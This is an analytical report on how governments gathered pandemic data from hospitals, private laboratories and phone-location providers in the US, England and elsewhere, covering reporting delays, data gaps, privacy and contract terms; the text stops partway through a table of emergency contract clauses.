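States with good systems of their own had little use for the federal one, HHS Protect. One of the three states that GAO interviewed received bed figures from its hospitals automatically every 10 minutes. It also asked hospitals how many beds were available, which it found more useful than the federal question about how many were in use. HHS knew of at least five states that did rely on HHS Protect.

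Hospitals did most of the work. HHS estimated that reporting took each hospital an hour and a half a day. For 6,200 hospitals, that is about 9,300 hours of staff time a day. Many who commented on HHS's estimate thought it was too low.

### Back to the CDC

Hospitals went back to the CDC's network in December 2022. They could return because the CDC had kept the network running for nursing homes and for its older work on infections. TeleTracking's contract ended on December 31, and its portal closed. HHS also transferred HHS Protect to the CDC, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General.

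CMS first tied the reporting condition to the public health emergency, then extended it to the end of April 2024. Reporting was voluntary for the next six months. A narrower condition with no end date took effect on November 1, 2024. It requires hospitals to send the CDC weekly figures on their beds and on patients with COVID-19, influenza and RSV, another respiratory virus. HHS can ask for more in a declared emergency, so it no longer needs to create a legal duty and a reporting channel after an outbreak has begun.

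### England's COVID-19 Data Store

England's National Health Service (NHS) also turned to private companies in March 2020, but to combine hospital figures with other data, such as emergency calls and test results. It did not need a company to collect the figures, because most English hospitals are public bodies that already reported to NHS England. For the combined database, called the COVID-19 Data Store, it used Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Palantir and Faculty, a London artificial intelligence company.

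Palantir charged £1 for its first three months. The government released the suppliers' contracts that June, after the news site openDemocracy and the campaign group Foxglove threatened to sue. According to openDemocracy, the original terms gave companies intellectual property rights in what they developed from the work, and government lawyers said a later amendment had fixed this problem in Faculty's contract.

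In December 2020 Palantir announced a new two-year contract worth up to £23.5 million (about $31.5 million). OpenDemocracy sued over the lack of public consultation, and in March 2021 the government agreed to consult before extending Palantir's role beyond the pandemic. NHS England later held a competition for a permanent system, the Federated Data Platform. In November 2023 a group of companies led by Palantir won the contract, worth up to £330 million over up to seven years. NHS England published the contract but blacked out much of the text.

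Keeping the system would cost more than the £1 price. By the time of the competition, NHS staff had used Palantir's software for more than three years, and any rival would have had to move their work to a new system. HHS could drop TeleTracking more easily because the portal did only one job, which the CDC's network could also do.

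## Measuring and cutting delay: test results from private laboratories

Federal hospital figures in 2020 were often wrong or incomplete. COVID-19 test results had the same faults and were also late, sometimes by more than a week. An official who wants results sooner has to find out which step is causing the delay, because extra machines shorten only the wait for testing, and a better data feed speeds up only the reporting of finished results, which may be sitting in a fax tray.

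### Where the days went

A swab goes to a laboratory, where it may wait to be tested. The laboratory sends the result to the doctor or patient and, separately, to a state or local health department. The state then passes its figures to the CDC.

Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp, the country's two largest commercial laboratories, published their average turnaround times for results. The table shows these times through the summer. Its sources are LabCorp's *Media Statement* (2020) of July 8 and similar statements from before and after that date, Quest Diagnostics' *Demand for COVID-19 molecular diagnostic testing continues to surge* (2020), and reports by the trade publication MedTech Dive (2020).

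| Date in 2020 | Company | Average time to deliver a result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 29 | Quest | 3 to 5 days; 1 day for priority patients | Quest Diagnostics |
| June 30 | LabCorp | 1 to 2 days, with 1 to 2 more expected | LabCorp |
| July 8 | LabCorp | 4 to 6 days | LabCorp |
| July 19 | LabCorp | 3 to 5 days | LabCorp |
| July 20 | Quest | 7 days or more; over 2 days for priority patients | MedTech Dive |
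| July 30 | LabCorp | 2 to 3 days | LabCorp |
| August | Quest | 1 to 2 days | MedTech Dive |
| August 26 | LabCorp | 1 to 2 days | LabCorp |

At the July peak, some Quest customers waited up to two weeks for results. LabCorp measured turnaround from when a courier picked up the sample, so it didn't count any time the swab spent at the collection site.

These averages combine the trip to the laboratory, the queue and the test itself. LabCorp gave hospital patients' samples priority, so its figures help to separate the three. On July 21 its chief executive said that hospital patients got results in 1.5 days on average and everyone else in about three to five, according to Becker's Hospital Review. If transport and testing took about as long for both groups, the queue accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the wait for patients outside hospitals.

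A laboratory's backlog is roughly the number of samples it finishes each day multiplied by the number of days each one spends there. On July 8 LabCorp could process 130,000 tests a day and took about five days to return a result, which implies a backlog of up to 650,000 samples. By July 19 it could process 165,000 a day and took about four days, which implies up to 660,000. The extra capacity had shortened the wait, but new orders were arriving so fast that the backlog had not shrunk.

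### After the health department has the result

Health departments' records cover the time from swab to laboratory result and the steps that follow. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, the median time from swab to reported result was two days in June 2020, and the slowest result took 29 days, according to *COVID-19 Contact Tracing in Two Counties*. The median time from swab to the start of a case investigation was four days, so the county took about as long to start an investigation as it had taken to get the result.

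*Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Contact Tracing During a Public Health Emergency* followed more of the steps at one local health department. At the median, the department received the result two days after the swab, telephoned the patient after four days, completed the interview after five and notified the patient's contacts after eight. Each median covers only the people who reached that step, so the gaps between them are approximate. About three-quarters of the time came after the department had the result, so faster laboratories would have done little for these contacts.

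Other departments had similar trouble. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing Efforts from Health Departments* (Spencer, Chung and colleagues, 2021) examined figures from 62 departments for the four weeks from June 25. In the median department, staff interviewed 57 percent of patients within 24 hours of receiving the report.

Mecklenburg's two-day median is much shorter than Quest's seven-day average, but it comes from June, before the worst of the backlog, and includes tests run by hospital and public laboratories. Delays also varied by place. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020*, which covered June to October, found medians from one to five days between swab and report. An agency should look at the slowest tenth of results as well as the median, since a county can have a short median while hundreds of infected people wait for weeks.

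### One swab in July

Suppose a drive-through site swabs a patient on Wednesday, July 8, after the day's courier has left, and sends the sample to LabCorp. The example uses the middle of LabCorp's range for that date and assumes that the laboratory and the state meet the reporting deadlines that HHS announced in June but did not expect everyone to meet until August.

| Stage | Time | Complete by | What would shorten it |
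|---|---|---|---|
| Swab to courier | 1 day | Thursday, July 9 | Later or more frequent pickups |
| Transport, queue, test and delivery to the patient | 5 days | Tuesday, July 14 | More machines and supplies; fewer low-priority tests |
| Laboratory to state health department | 1 day | Wednesday, July 15 | Automatic electronic reports |
| State to CDC | 1 day | Thursday, July 16 | Automatic transfer in a common format |

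The test enters the national count eight days after the swab. Making both reporting steps instant would cut the delay to six days, while returning LabCorp to its average of one or two days would cut it to four or five. So in July, the best way to speed up the national figures was to test faster. By late August, the two reporting steps would have taken about as long as LabCorp's part, and speeding them up would have been just as worthwhile.

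Adding machines was slow because supplies were short. Quest tried to reduce orders for lower-risk patients, and in July it won permission from the Food and Drug Administration to pool samples. Pooling means testing several people's samples together. If the pool is negative, everyone in it is clear, and if it is positive, the laboratory tests each person separately. With *n* people in a pool and a share *p* of samples positive, the expected number of tests per person is

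1/*n* + 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Pools of four require 0.33 tests per person when 2 percent of samples are positive, a saving of two-thirds. At the 13 percent that Mecklenburg County recorded in June, they require 0.68, a saving of a third. Pooling therefore helps least in a surge, and infected patients have to wait for a second test. Quest Diagnostics (2020) itself said that pooling was "not a magic bullet."

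An agency can measure most of these stages if each record includes the right dates. HHS's June instructions required the dates of the test order, specimen collection and result. A health department could add the date it received the report. But HHS did not ask for the date the sample reached the laboratory, so officials could not tell whether slow delivery or a queue at the laboratory had delayed a result.

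### What the early figures left out

Many results that did arrive were hard to interpret. Officials relied heavily on positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, because a high rate suggests many infections are going undetected. The table shows how easily positivity can mislead in an invented state where laboratories run 1,000 tests and find 100 infected people.

| What the state counts | Calculation | Apparent positivity |
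|---|---|---|
| Every test | 100 / 1,000 | 10 percent |
| Every positive, but 400 negatives never arrive | 100 / 600 | 17 percent |
| People instead of tests, when 800 people took the 1,000 tests | 100 / 800 | 12.5 percent |
| Viral tests plus 163 antibody tests, all negative | 100 / 1,163 | 8.6 percent |

All three kinds of error occurred in 2020. The American Clinical Laboratory Association told HHS that some states did not distinguish "detected" from "not detected" results. Some states counted only results that arrived electronically, while others also counted faxed ones. Route Fifty reported that for much of the pandemic some states counted people instead of tests, which made them appear to be testing much less than others.

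Mixing viral and antibody tests caused more of a scandal. Viral tests detect current infections, while antibody tests detect signs of past ones. In May 2020 the CDC confirmed that it was adding the two together, according to The Atlantic's *‘How Could the CDC Make That Mistake?’* (2020). Pennsylvania, Texas, Georgia and Vermont were doing the same, although states had tied their plans for reopening businesses to such figures. Virginia had just stopped, and its governor apologized. The Florida public radio station WUSF (2020) noticed that the CDC had changed a heading on its website from "Viral Testing" to "Testing," and that the positivity rate shown there had since dropped by two percentage points.

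The CDC did not know which states were combining viral and antibody tests in their totals. It gave the Associated Press a list of nine that were, but two of them, Alabama and Kansas, said they kept the results separate. A second list, of 18 states that supposedly sent only viral tests, included three that had admitted to mixing. Antibody tests made up about 14 percent of Georgia's total and 3 percent of Mississippi's.

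Rapid antigen tests, which schools and nursing homes began using later in the year, created another gap in the data. When The COVID Tracking Project checked 56 states and territories, only 12 published separate antigen totals. Nine combined antigen results with those from other tests, 19 published only results from PCR (the standard laboratory method), and 16 had unclear policies.

Records also lacked basic facts about the patient. Race was missing from 36 percent of the CDC's case records through September 25, 2020, and ethnicity from 47 percent, according to *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race and Ethnicity in CDC COVID-19 Case-Level Surveillance*. Race was missing from fewer than 1 percent of records in the District of Columbia but nearly all records in Oklahoma. A missing address was worse for contact tracers, who might not know which county the patient lived in or where to call.

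### The duty to report every result

The CARES Act required laboratories to report every test result and let HHS decide how and when. HHS issued its instructions about ten weeks later in *COVID-19 Pandemic Response, Laboratory Data Reporting* (2020). It told laboratories to send all results, including negative ones, within 24 hours to the health department where the patient lived. States would remove identifying details and forward the data to the CDC every day.

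Each record had to contain 18 items, among them the type of test, the result, and the patient's age, race, ethnicity, sex, ZIP code and county. The state would also receive names, street addresses and phone numbers but would not pass them on. HHS admitted that it was asking for more than in the past and gave everyone until August 1 to comply.

The OCC had given its nine banks about a month in 2008, but the banks already held most of what it wanted. The laboratories did not, because they seldom meet patients and can report only what the doctor or testing site sends with the sample. The American Clinical Laboratory Association made this point in its reply of June 23 and asked HHS for more time. It added that many states would not accept a correction when a laboratory obtained missing details later. Most states' systems had no field for the code that identifies the testing device, which was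 a required item. The CDC also still wanted daily data directly from six commercial laboratories, which meant that it could receive the same test twice.

The association had an obvious interest in lighter duties, but it was right about where the information was being lost. A laboratory that held back a positive result until someone found out the patient's race would be putting other people at risk. HHS asked doctors and testing sites to try to collect the details, but the law placed the duty to report on laboratories. HHS could have required every order form sent with a sample to include the details or a note that the patient had declined to answer.

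HHS released its technical specifications on Friday, July 31, the day before the deadline, according to the American Hospital Association's notice *HHS releases COVID-19 laboratory data reporting specifications* (2020). The following Monday, CDC (2020) told laboratories to make "every reasonable effort" to report the required items, wording that allowed them to leave many items blank.

Counts of tests became more complete as states joined the CDC's program for detailed test data. By early 2021 all but two jurisdictions were counting tests instead of people. There is much less evidence of progress on patient details. The CDC case records cover January to September 2020 as a whole, so they cannot show whether reporting improved in August. *Precision Public Health and Structural Racism in the United States* cites research by Krieger and colleagues that found compliance was still far from complete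 after the deadline. In May 2021 two members of the COVID Tracking Project still described the race and ethnicity data as highly incomplete.

### The volunteers who kept the national count

Until the CDC's program covered the country, the best-known national count came from the COVID Tracking Project, whose journalists and volunteers copied totals from state health departments' websites. The White House cited the project's counts in official reports. When the CDC published its own figures in May 2020, many states had not yet begun sending it detailed data. The project wrote a paper comparing the federal figures with the states'.

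The project's notes were probably as valuable as its totals. The volunteers recorded what each state was counting and when the method changed, so a reader could tell a real rise in testing from a batch of old faxes that a state had entered all at once. The project's members later argued that the lack of such explanations from the states and the CDC damaged public trust more than any single reporting practice did. They may have underrated the importance of the missing data, which explanations could not replace, but explanations took little effort and the CDC could have provided them from the start.

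The volunteers could copy only what states chose to publish. They had no individual records and could not make states agree on a definition, and they stopped collecting data after about a year. The federal government had been relying on people who had no obligation to continue and could have stopped during any of the surges.

### England's contracted laboratories

By contrast, England had a national testing program under one department, but it still struggled to get results to local officials. In 2019 its public laboratories could run only about 1,000 diagnostic tests a day, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Module 7 Closing Submissions* (2025) to the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reported the inquiry's findings that this shortage of capacity halted most community testing by March 2020 and left policymakers with little data on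 how the virus was spreading.

The department then brought in private companies and universities. The first of its large "Lighthouse" laboratories opened in Milton Keynes on April 9, and by the end of May national capacity had reached 200,000 tests a day. Deloitte, a consulting firm, helped set up testing sites and home delivery and designed the digital platform where people booked tests and registered their kits.

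In May a member of Parliament asked whether Deloitte's contract required it to report positive cases to Public Health England, the national public health agency, and to local authorities. On June 11 the minister answered that it did not (Parallel Parliament, *Deloitte*, 2020). A member had also asked on June 8 what the department was doing to get the results to local authorities. The reply came ten weeks later and described Deloitte's work as professional support (Parallel Parliament). A third question was why the contract contained no duty to report. In January 2021 a minister answered that Deloitte's role had focused on facilities, delivery and the platform (Parallel Parliament).

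Privacy International's *Deloitte runs testing centers but is not required to report cases* blames Deloitte's contract for preventing the sharing of data that health officials arguably needed. It probably gives one clause too much weight. The laboratories received samples marked with a barcode and no personal data, so a laboratory might know that a sample was positive without knowing whose it was. Somebody had to match the barcode to the patient's registration before a local official could act on the result. The department ran the program and could have arranged this matching whatever Deloitte's contract required.

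But the ministers didn't explain in their answers who did have the duty, or how quickly they had to act. Outsiders couldn't find this out from the contracts either. openDemocracy's *Deloitte’s COVID ‘bonanza’* found that the department had paid Deloitte £38.8 million in July 2020 for unspecified test and trace services, separate from £22 million in published contracts. It found no sign of a contract for the larger sum.

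Local access to test data required another agreement. Devon County Council's *COVID-19 data protection record* quotes the Health Secretary telling Parliament that the data were available to local public health directors who had signed a "data protection record." Nottinghamshire's version, Public Health England's *COVID-19 Testing Rapid Data Sharing Contract* (2020), is labeled as fully executed on July 14, about 14 weeks after the Milton Keynes laboratory opened. Other councils may have signed earlier, and some may have received summary figures before signing. Still, the date suggests that paperwork could add months to a process that everyone was trying to shorten by hours. Another of these agreements, Public Health England's *2019-nCoV Rapid Data Sharing Contract* (2020), was due to expire on September 30, 2020, unless an emergency notice on the use of patient information kept it in force.

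The Department of Health and Social Care conceded to the inquiry that data had moved slowly between incompatible systems. It defended its large laboratories partly by arguing that a scattered network could not have guaranteed consistent national data. That argument is fair for national totals, but a local director trying to stop an outbreak at a factory needed to know who had tested positive and where they lived, and could get this from a central database only with permission to see it.

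The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) on November 19, 2026. The next day, the Association of Directors of Public Health recalled that poor access to real-time data had made it "incredibly challenging" to monitor what local measures achieved (ADPH, 2026). Its members still want the health service and local authorities to routinely share data down to postcode level.

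## Using location data that phone companies and platforms chose to release

The CARES Act required laboratories to report test results, but it did not require technology companies to report how much people were moving. In the spring of 2020, officials who wanted to know whether the public was staying home mostly used data that companies chose to release. The data came quickly. Google published its first reports on April 2, two weeks after California became the first state to order its residents to stay home, and Apple followed on April 14. But the companies decided what to measure, who could see the data and when to stop releasing it. Between April and October 2022, Apple, Google and Meta (the parent company of Facebook) ended the reports that officials had been using.

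### From a phone's position to a published figure

Location brokers gather positions from phone apps and sell data derived from them. *Emerging geo-data sources to reveal human mobility dynamics during COVID-19 pandemic* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes this process at SafeGraph, a broker whose data covered about 45 million devices, or 10 percent of those in the United States. Software groups a phone's nearby location points into clusters and treats a cluster that lasts at least a minute as a visit. It also infers where the phone's owner lives. Analysts can then count homes and visits by neighborhood, county or state.

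Small differences in the definition of staying home affect the results. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, a CDC study by Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues that used SafeGraph's data, counted a phone as at home all day if it stayed within 150 meters of its usual nighttime location. Cuebiq, a rival data broker, set the limit at 330 feet, or about 100 meters, in its *Shelter-In-Place Analysis*. Someone who went no farther than 120 meters from home would therefore count as staying home in the CDC study but not in Cuebiq's analysis.

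*Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes Google's method. Google used data from people who had turned on Location History, which is off by default. For each day and area, it counted how many of them visited each type of place, such as parks or transit stations, and added random noise to the count. It then compared the result with a baseline, the median for the same day of the week over the five weeks from January 3 to February 6, 2020.

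The invented figures below are for transit stations in one county on Friday, March 20, 2020.

| Friday | Actual visitors | Noise | Count that Google uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 3 | 1,180 | +3 | 1,183 |
| January 10 | 1,240 | −6 | 1,234 |
| January 17 | 1,205 | +8 | 1,213 |
| January 24 | 1,260 | −2 | 1,258 |
| January 31 | 1,215 | +4 | 1,219 |
| March 20 | 610 | −4 | 606 |

The median of the five January counts is 1,219, so the change for March 20 is 606/1,219 − 1, or −50.3 percent. Without the noise it would be 610/1,215 − 1, or −49.8 percent, so the noise makes little difference in a county of this size.

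Google then checked whether noise could have distorted the figure. It drew the noise for county counts from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 4.55, so 97.5 percent of the time the noise changed a count by no more than about 17 (4.55 × ln 40 ≈ 17). If the March count and the baseline were each off by up to 17, travel could have been anywhere from 48 percent of normal (589/1,236) to 52 percent (623/1,202). Google withheld a figure if either end of this range was more than 10 percentage points from the calculated value. The range here is only about 4 points wide, so the figure passes.

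A rural county with 200 such visitors on a normal Friday and 104 on March 20 would fail, because its range runs from 40 to 66 percent. Google also dropped any area smaller than 3 square kilometers and any count below 100, so figures for small places could disappear when travel fell furthest. A county with 400 visitors on a normal Friday would be left out of the report on a day when only 90 came.

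The noise hides whether any particular person is in the count. Google designed it to satisfy a standard known as differential privacy:

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S].

Here D₁ and D₂ are sets of records that differ only by one person's data for one day, A is the procedure that produces the published figure, and S is any set of possible results. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. For a single county count, ε was 0.22, so adding or removing one person's data for a day could change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.25. For all of a person's visits to public places in a day, ε could reach 1.76, which raises the maximum factor to 5.8.

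Officials could easily misread the finished index. In its guide for health officials, Google advised against comparing weekends with weekdays, because each day of the week had its own baseline. If 600 people visit on a Friday with a baseline of 1,200 and 600 visit on a Sunday with a baseline of 800, the change is −50 percent for Friday but −25 percent for Sunday. The baselines came from January and early February, so in much of the world a rise in park visits by June might only reflect better weather. Google also warned that a change of method had shifted the figures for some regions up or down from mid-April 2020, and a reader who missed that note might have mistaken the shift for people tiring of lockdown.

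### Who measured what, and on what terms

The table draws mainly on Sganzerla Martinez's *Convergence in Mobility Data Sets From Apple, Google, and Meta* and *The Use of Human Mobility Data in Public Health Emergencies* (Balsari, Buckee and colleagues, 2022).

| Source | What it measured | Coverage | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Visits to types of place; time at home | Users with Location History on, in 135 countries or regions | Anyone |
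| Apple | Requests for directions in Apple Maps | 63 countries or regions | Anyone |
| Meta | Movement between squares about 600 meters across | Users with location services on, in 198 countries and territories | Approved partners; anyone for simpler versions |
| SafeGraph | Time at home; visits to places | About 10 percent of US devices | Approved users, free at first |
| Cuebiq | Distance from home; visits to places | Users of partner apps | Approved users, free at first |
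| Mobile operators | Subscribers moving between masts or areas | One operator's customers, unless a regulator combines several | Whoever had a contract |

Apple's reports, which counted requests for directions, were the least direct measure of movement. Azarmi and Crawford point out in *Use of Aggregated Location Information and COVID-19* that a fall in requests for walking directions did not mean people had stopped walking, since they may not have needed directions for a stroll around the block. According to CrisisReady's *COVID-19 User Feedback Project* (2021), the governor of Massachusetts looked at Apple's reports but told an analyst to focus on Facebook's data, which were more detailed.

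More detailed data came with more conditions. Facebook began collecting data for a region only when a group there joined its program, so groups that joined late often had no data from January and February 2020 for comparison. CrisisReady found that teams in Tennessee and British Columbia had to look for other sources. Google's reports had a fixed baseline for every region. The company intended its newest figures to be 48 hours old, but by September CDC (2020) was warning on its website that Google's data often lagged behind other sources.

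### What the CDC bought

The CDC used data from SafeGraph, Cuebiq and Google to follow movement by state and county on its public COVID Data Tracker. It paid nothing for the data in the first year. Google's reports stayed free, but in 2021 the CDC began paying the two brokers, SafeGraph and Cuebiq.

The CDC ordered a year of SafeGraph's data for $420,000 on April 16, 2021. According to the CDC's *SafeGraph Aggregated Mobility Insight Data* (2021), the agency bought it without competition under an HHS justification for COVID-19 purchases that expired two days later. On June 3 it ordered a year of Cuebiq's data for $208,000. In its award notice, *Mobility Insights Data* (2021), the agency wrote that its response would be "detrimentally affected" without the data and that it expected to hold a competition for any later purchase. The two orders totaled $628,000, about a sixteenth of HHS's first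 contract with TeleTracking. The CDC had already built a public service on free data, so it was probably in a weak position to refuse the price.

The CDC's director, Walensky (2022), described the terms of the CDC's contracts with the brokers in a letter to Senator Ron Johnson. The data stayed on the brokers' platforms. Only five CDC employees could use Cuebiq's platform, and Cuebiq's staff reviewed results before anyone could download them. The contracts barred the CDC from giving the purchased data to other federal, state or local agencies, though it could publish and share its analyses. A state health department would have needed its own contract to run its own analyses. When the orders expired, the CDC lost access to the platforms and kept only the totals and results it had already produced.

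Walensky wrote that the CDC had used mobility data mainly to study business closures, stay-at-home orders and other measures against COVID-19. The agency's orders for the data also covered research on natural disasters, chronic disease and toxic exposures. Walensky said that including these topics saved money and that little research on them had taken place.

The news site Motherboard had obtained CDC documents that mentioned "hourly monitoring of activity in curfew zones" and counts of visits to pharmacies that gave vaccines. The documents also proposed tracking visits to schools and examining the effects of policy on the Navajo Nation. Walensky replied that the CDC "does not and could not" use the data to monitor compliance with COVID-19 orders or to track individuals. Her claim about individuals is plausible, since the data were totals. Her claim about compliance is harder to reconcile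 with the documents, one of which proposed using mobility data on curfews and border closures "to show compliance." Even totals could show the CDC whether a neighborhood was keeping a curfew.

### Forty-one countries, nine working projects

Smartphone data were much less useful in poorer countries. Only 6.6 percent of the poorest fifth of Africans had mobile internet, while 55.3 percent had a mobile phone. Phone companies' mast records also cover basic phones, so a World Bank team set out to obtain those records for COVID-19 work in 41 countries, 28 of them in Africa.

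| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Considered | 41 |
| Team sought access | 37 |
| Operator agreed within seven months | 16 |
| Government also agreed within seven months | 5 |
| Fully working within twelve months | 9 |

Governments were a bigger obstacle than operators. In almost half of the 37 countries, the main difficulty was getting political or regulatory approval. In nearly a fifth, the team could not sign an agreement with the data holder. Cost was the main obstacle in only one country, though operators that offered data for free were often unwilling to pay lawyers to review a long contract. Some operators had exclusive agreements with other organizations, and others were too busy keeping their networks running while people worked from home.

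Seven operators agreed but had no working project a year later. Three were in countries with presidential elections in 2020, when even totals of people's movements were politically sensitive. In three other countries, talks with the government continued, and in the seventh, the data cost too much.

The first success was in a country where researchers had already used an operator's data to model a cholera outbreak. The researchers and the operator trusted each other and already had a contract and the regulator's permission. The researchers wrote programs that the operator ran on its own computers, so individual records stayed with the operator. In another country, a government agency already received data from every operator for a transport project and readily agreed to the new use.

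Elsewhere the team had to arrange access to operators' data during the emergency. By the time it finished, some countries were winding down the lockdowns the data were meant to help assess. A government that wants operators' data in the next epidemic should sign the agreement now and test it on a routine task such as traffic planning.

In April 2020 the European Commission asked phone operators for anonymous totals, and 17 of them, covering 22 member states and Norway, sent its Joint Research Centre counts of trips between areas. The operators divided up their territory and counted trips in different ways, so the centre had to build an index from the counts before it could compare countries. The operators took part voluntarily, although European law now also provides for access to such data in emergencies.

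### What the data revealed about stay-at-home orders

Moreland and colleagues compared the 28 days before and after each mandatory state or territorial order and found that movement fell in 2,295 of 2,351 counties, or 97.6 percent. Movement rose again when the orders ended.

Some of the fall in movement would have happened without stay-at-home orders. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also used SafeGraph's data. Their paper, *Mobility and Engagement Following the SARS-Cov-2 Outbreak* (Atkinson, Dolmas and colleagues, 2020), found that most of the decline came in the week of March 15, across the whole country at once. California issued the first state order on March 19, so most Americans had cut back before their own state told them to. Moreland and colleagues found that, in the two weeks after California's order, movement also fell in counties whose states had not yet issued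 one. People were reacting to the news, closed schools and canceled events.

An international comparison gives a rough idea of how much lockdowns contributed to the fall in movement. In *Measuring the effect of Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions (NPIs) on mobility*, Snoeijer, Burger and colleagues (2021) related Apple's figures for 59 countries and Google's for 124 to the restrictions each country had imposed. Movement fell by an average of 61 percent in Apple's data and 57 percent in Google's. A lockdown accounted for 13 percentage points in Apple's data and about 16 or 17 in Google's. Between 46 and 50 points were not attributed to any single measure. In Sweden, which had no lockdown, movement still fell by 30 percent in Apple's data. Governments usually imposed several restrictions around the same time, so the figure for lockdowns may include some of the effect of closing schools and shops.

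Apple's and Google's figures were largely consistent on how far movement fell in each country, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.78. They were much less consistent on how fast it fell, with correlations of 0.26 for shops and recreation and 0.54 for transit stations. An official could rely on either source to judge whether movement in a country had largely stopped, but not to judge which of two countries had reached that point sooner.

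None of these studies measured how many infections the orders prevented, a harder question left to epidemiologists. But governments could see from the data within days whether people were staying home, which had not been possible on this scale in any earlier epidemic.

### Whom the phones missed

SafeGraph's sample matched the US census well overall, but Li and colleagues note that its coverage was lower in rural areas and underserved communities. The data did not include individual users' age or race, so buyers could not check directly who was missing.

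In a 2021 audit, Coston and colleagues used North Carolina's voter records to test how well SafeGraph's data covered different groups. The records list who voted, where, and each voter's age and race. The researchers compared the number of people who voted at each polling place in the 2018 general election with the number of visits in SafeGraph's data. Coverage was lower where more of the voters were older or nonwhite, groups also at higher risk from COVID-19. The audit could not identify individual phones, and people who vote in person may differ from those who don't, but few other events produce an official count of everyone who visited a building on a given day.

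How much uneven coverage matters depends on how the data are used. Suppose two clinics each have 1,000 visitors a day, and the data include 10 percent of visitors at the first and 5 percent at the second, giving counts of 100 and 50. If visits to both fall by half, the data correctly show a 50 percent fall at each. But an official who uses the counts to divide up staff or vaccine would send twice as much to the first clinic. Coston and colleagues warned of this kind of error. Even the percentages are reliable only if people missing from the data changed their habits about as much as those included, and people who had to go out to work may not have.

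### The privacy objection

Azarmi and Crawford, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, explain that location records are sensitive because they can reveal a visit to a cancer center, a mosque or an immigration lawyer. Removing names does little to protect people. In one anonymous data set, researchers could identify 95 percent of people from four location points each. Azarmi and Crawford also warn that governments quickly find new uses for data they hold.

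Consent is another weakness. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks most people in SafeGraph's data very likely do not know they are in it, because it is so hard to find out which apps pass data to which brokers (EFF). Senator Johnson, citing Motherboard's report, objected that the CDC had bought data covering at least 20 million phone users a day (Office of Senator Ron Johnson, 2022).

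The usual reply is aggregation, which Azarmi and Crawford themselves favor. The company keeps the individual records and gives the government only totals, which are enough to show whether a county is staying home. This largely answers the fear that officials will follow individuals, but it protects groups less. Balsari and colleagues point out that totals for an abortion clinic, a gay bar or a mosque can expose everyone who goes there to harm. Cuebiq left such places, along with churches and demonstrations, out of the data it sold to the CDC. Walensky's letter describes no similar exclusion for SafeGraph.

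Restricting data to a stated purpose offers some protection against new uses. One large East Coast city asked the researchers analyzing its data not to share them with the police. Singapore's experience suggests the city was right to worry. People there were angry when they learned that police could use data from the country's contact tracing app, and trust in the government fell. The CDC, by contrast, bought SafeGraph's data under an emergency justification but planned to make them available for "agency-wide use." This is the critics' best point, and the CDC could have avoided the criticism by buying data for COVID-19 under the emergency rules and data for other purposes through a normal competition.

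Deletion is harder to judge. The European Commission planned to delete the operators' data when the emergency ended. The CDC never held the brokers' full data, so it had less to delete, but it kept its own totals under federal records rules. Keeping county-level totals carries little risk, and without them nobody could compare the next epidemic with COVID-19.

### Apple, Meta and Google stop

Apple's last figures were for April 14, 2022. The company also took down its past reports, so anyone who had not saved a copy lost access to the whole series. Sganzerla Martinez records the closure but gives no reason for it.

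Meta's detailed movement data ended on May 22. Balsari and colleagues had described the company's plans in April, so its partners had some warning. The data ended partly because phone operating systems had begun asking users almost every week whether they still wanted to share their location history, and many stopped. Agencies that relied on Meta therefore also relied on the companies that made the phones' software. Meta planned to replace the data with another kind that covered more people in less detail. The smallest map squares would be 2.4 kilometers across, 16 times the area of the old ones and too coarse for a small island. About 10 of Meta's 35 data sets would change, including those that relief agencies used most.

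Google had said from the start that it would publish its reports only as long as health officials found them useful against COVID-19. It stopped updating them on October 15, 2022, but left the old figures online (Google, 2022). By then the CDC's orders with SafeGraph and Cuebiq had expired, and SafeGraph had stopped supplying data to researchers in July, according to *SafeGraph*, a guide from Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University. Economists also lost a source of current data. In India, Google's reports had become a closely watched sign of economic activity, alongside electricity use, according to BQ Prime's *Google Mobility, Covid's Most-Tracked Indicator, Is Signing Off*.

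Sganzerla Martinez tried to persuade the companies to continue by showing that the data were useful beyond the pandemic. The study examined a winter storm that struck Texas from February 13 to 17, 2021. All three companies' data showed a sharp fall in movement in Texas and no such fall in Georgia, which had no snow. But the lowest point came on February 14 in Meta's data, February 19 in Google's and February 21 in Apple's. The last two dates were after the storm had ended, perhaps because the study grouped the data into seven-day periods.

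The storm is good evidence that the reports measured something real, but weaker evidence that relief officials needed them, since the study does not identify any decision that the data improved. Such evidence is scarce, according to Balsari and colleagues, because companies want proof that the data help before they release more, and researchers need more data to produce that proof.

A government could also replace these mobility reports with data from its own small panel of volunteers. *Replacing discontinued Big Tech mobility reports* (Finazzi, 2022) estimated that one phone for every 1,000 to 10,000 people could be enough to reproduce such reports, or roughly 33,000 to 330,000 volunteers in the United States. A panel that small could not track individual neighborhoods, but a health agency could recruit it to match the population by age, race and income, ask everyone's permission, and keep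 it running between emergencies.

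## Writing terms that outlast the emergency

Apple, Google and Meta could end their mobility reports because they had never made a binding promise to continue them. A government can get such a promise by contract or impose a duty by law, but both are easier before an emergency, when it has time to argue about wording and can still look for another supplier. After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress created a financial data office with the power to subpoena companies. In 2023 the European Union passed a law that lets public bodies demand company data in a crisis. By mid-2026 the US office was losing nearly two-thirds of its staff, and EU lawmakers were working on proposals to narrow that law.

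### Ten clauses to settle in advance

The table uses the earlier example of a state that wanted to know how much gasoline was left at privately owned stations after a hurricane. The loose versions of the terms leave more to the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time than the strict versions, which leave little to decide later.

| Clause | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The governor has declared an emergency | The energy office thinks supplies are at risk |
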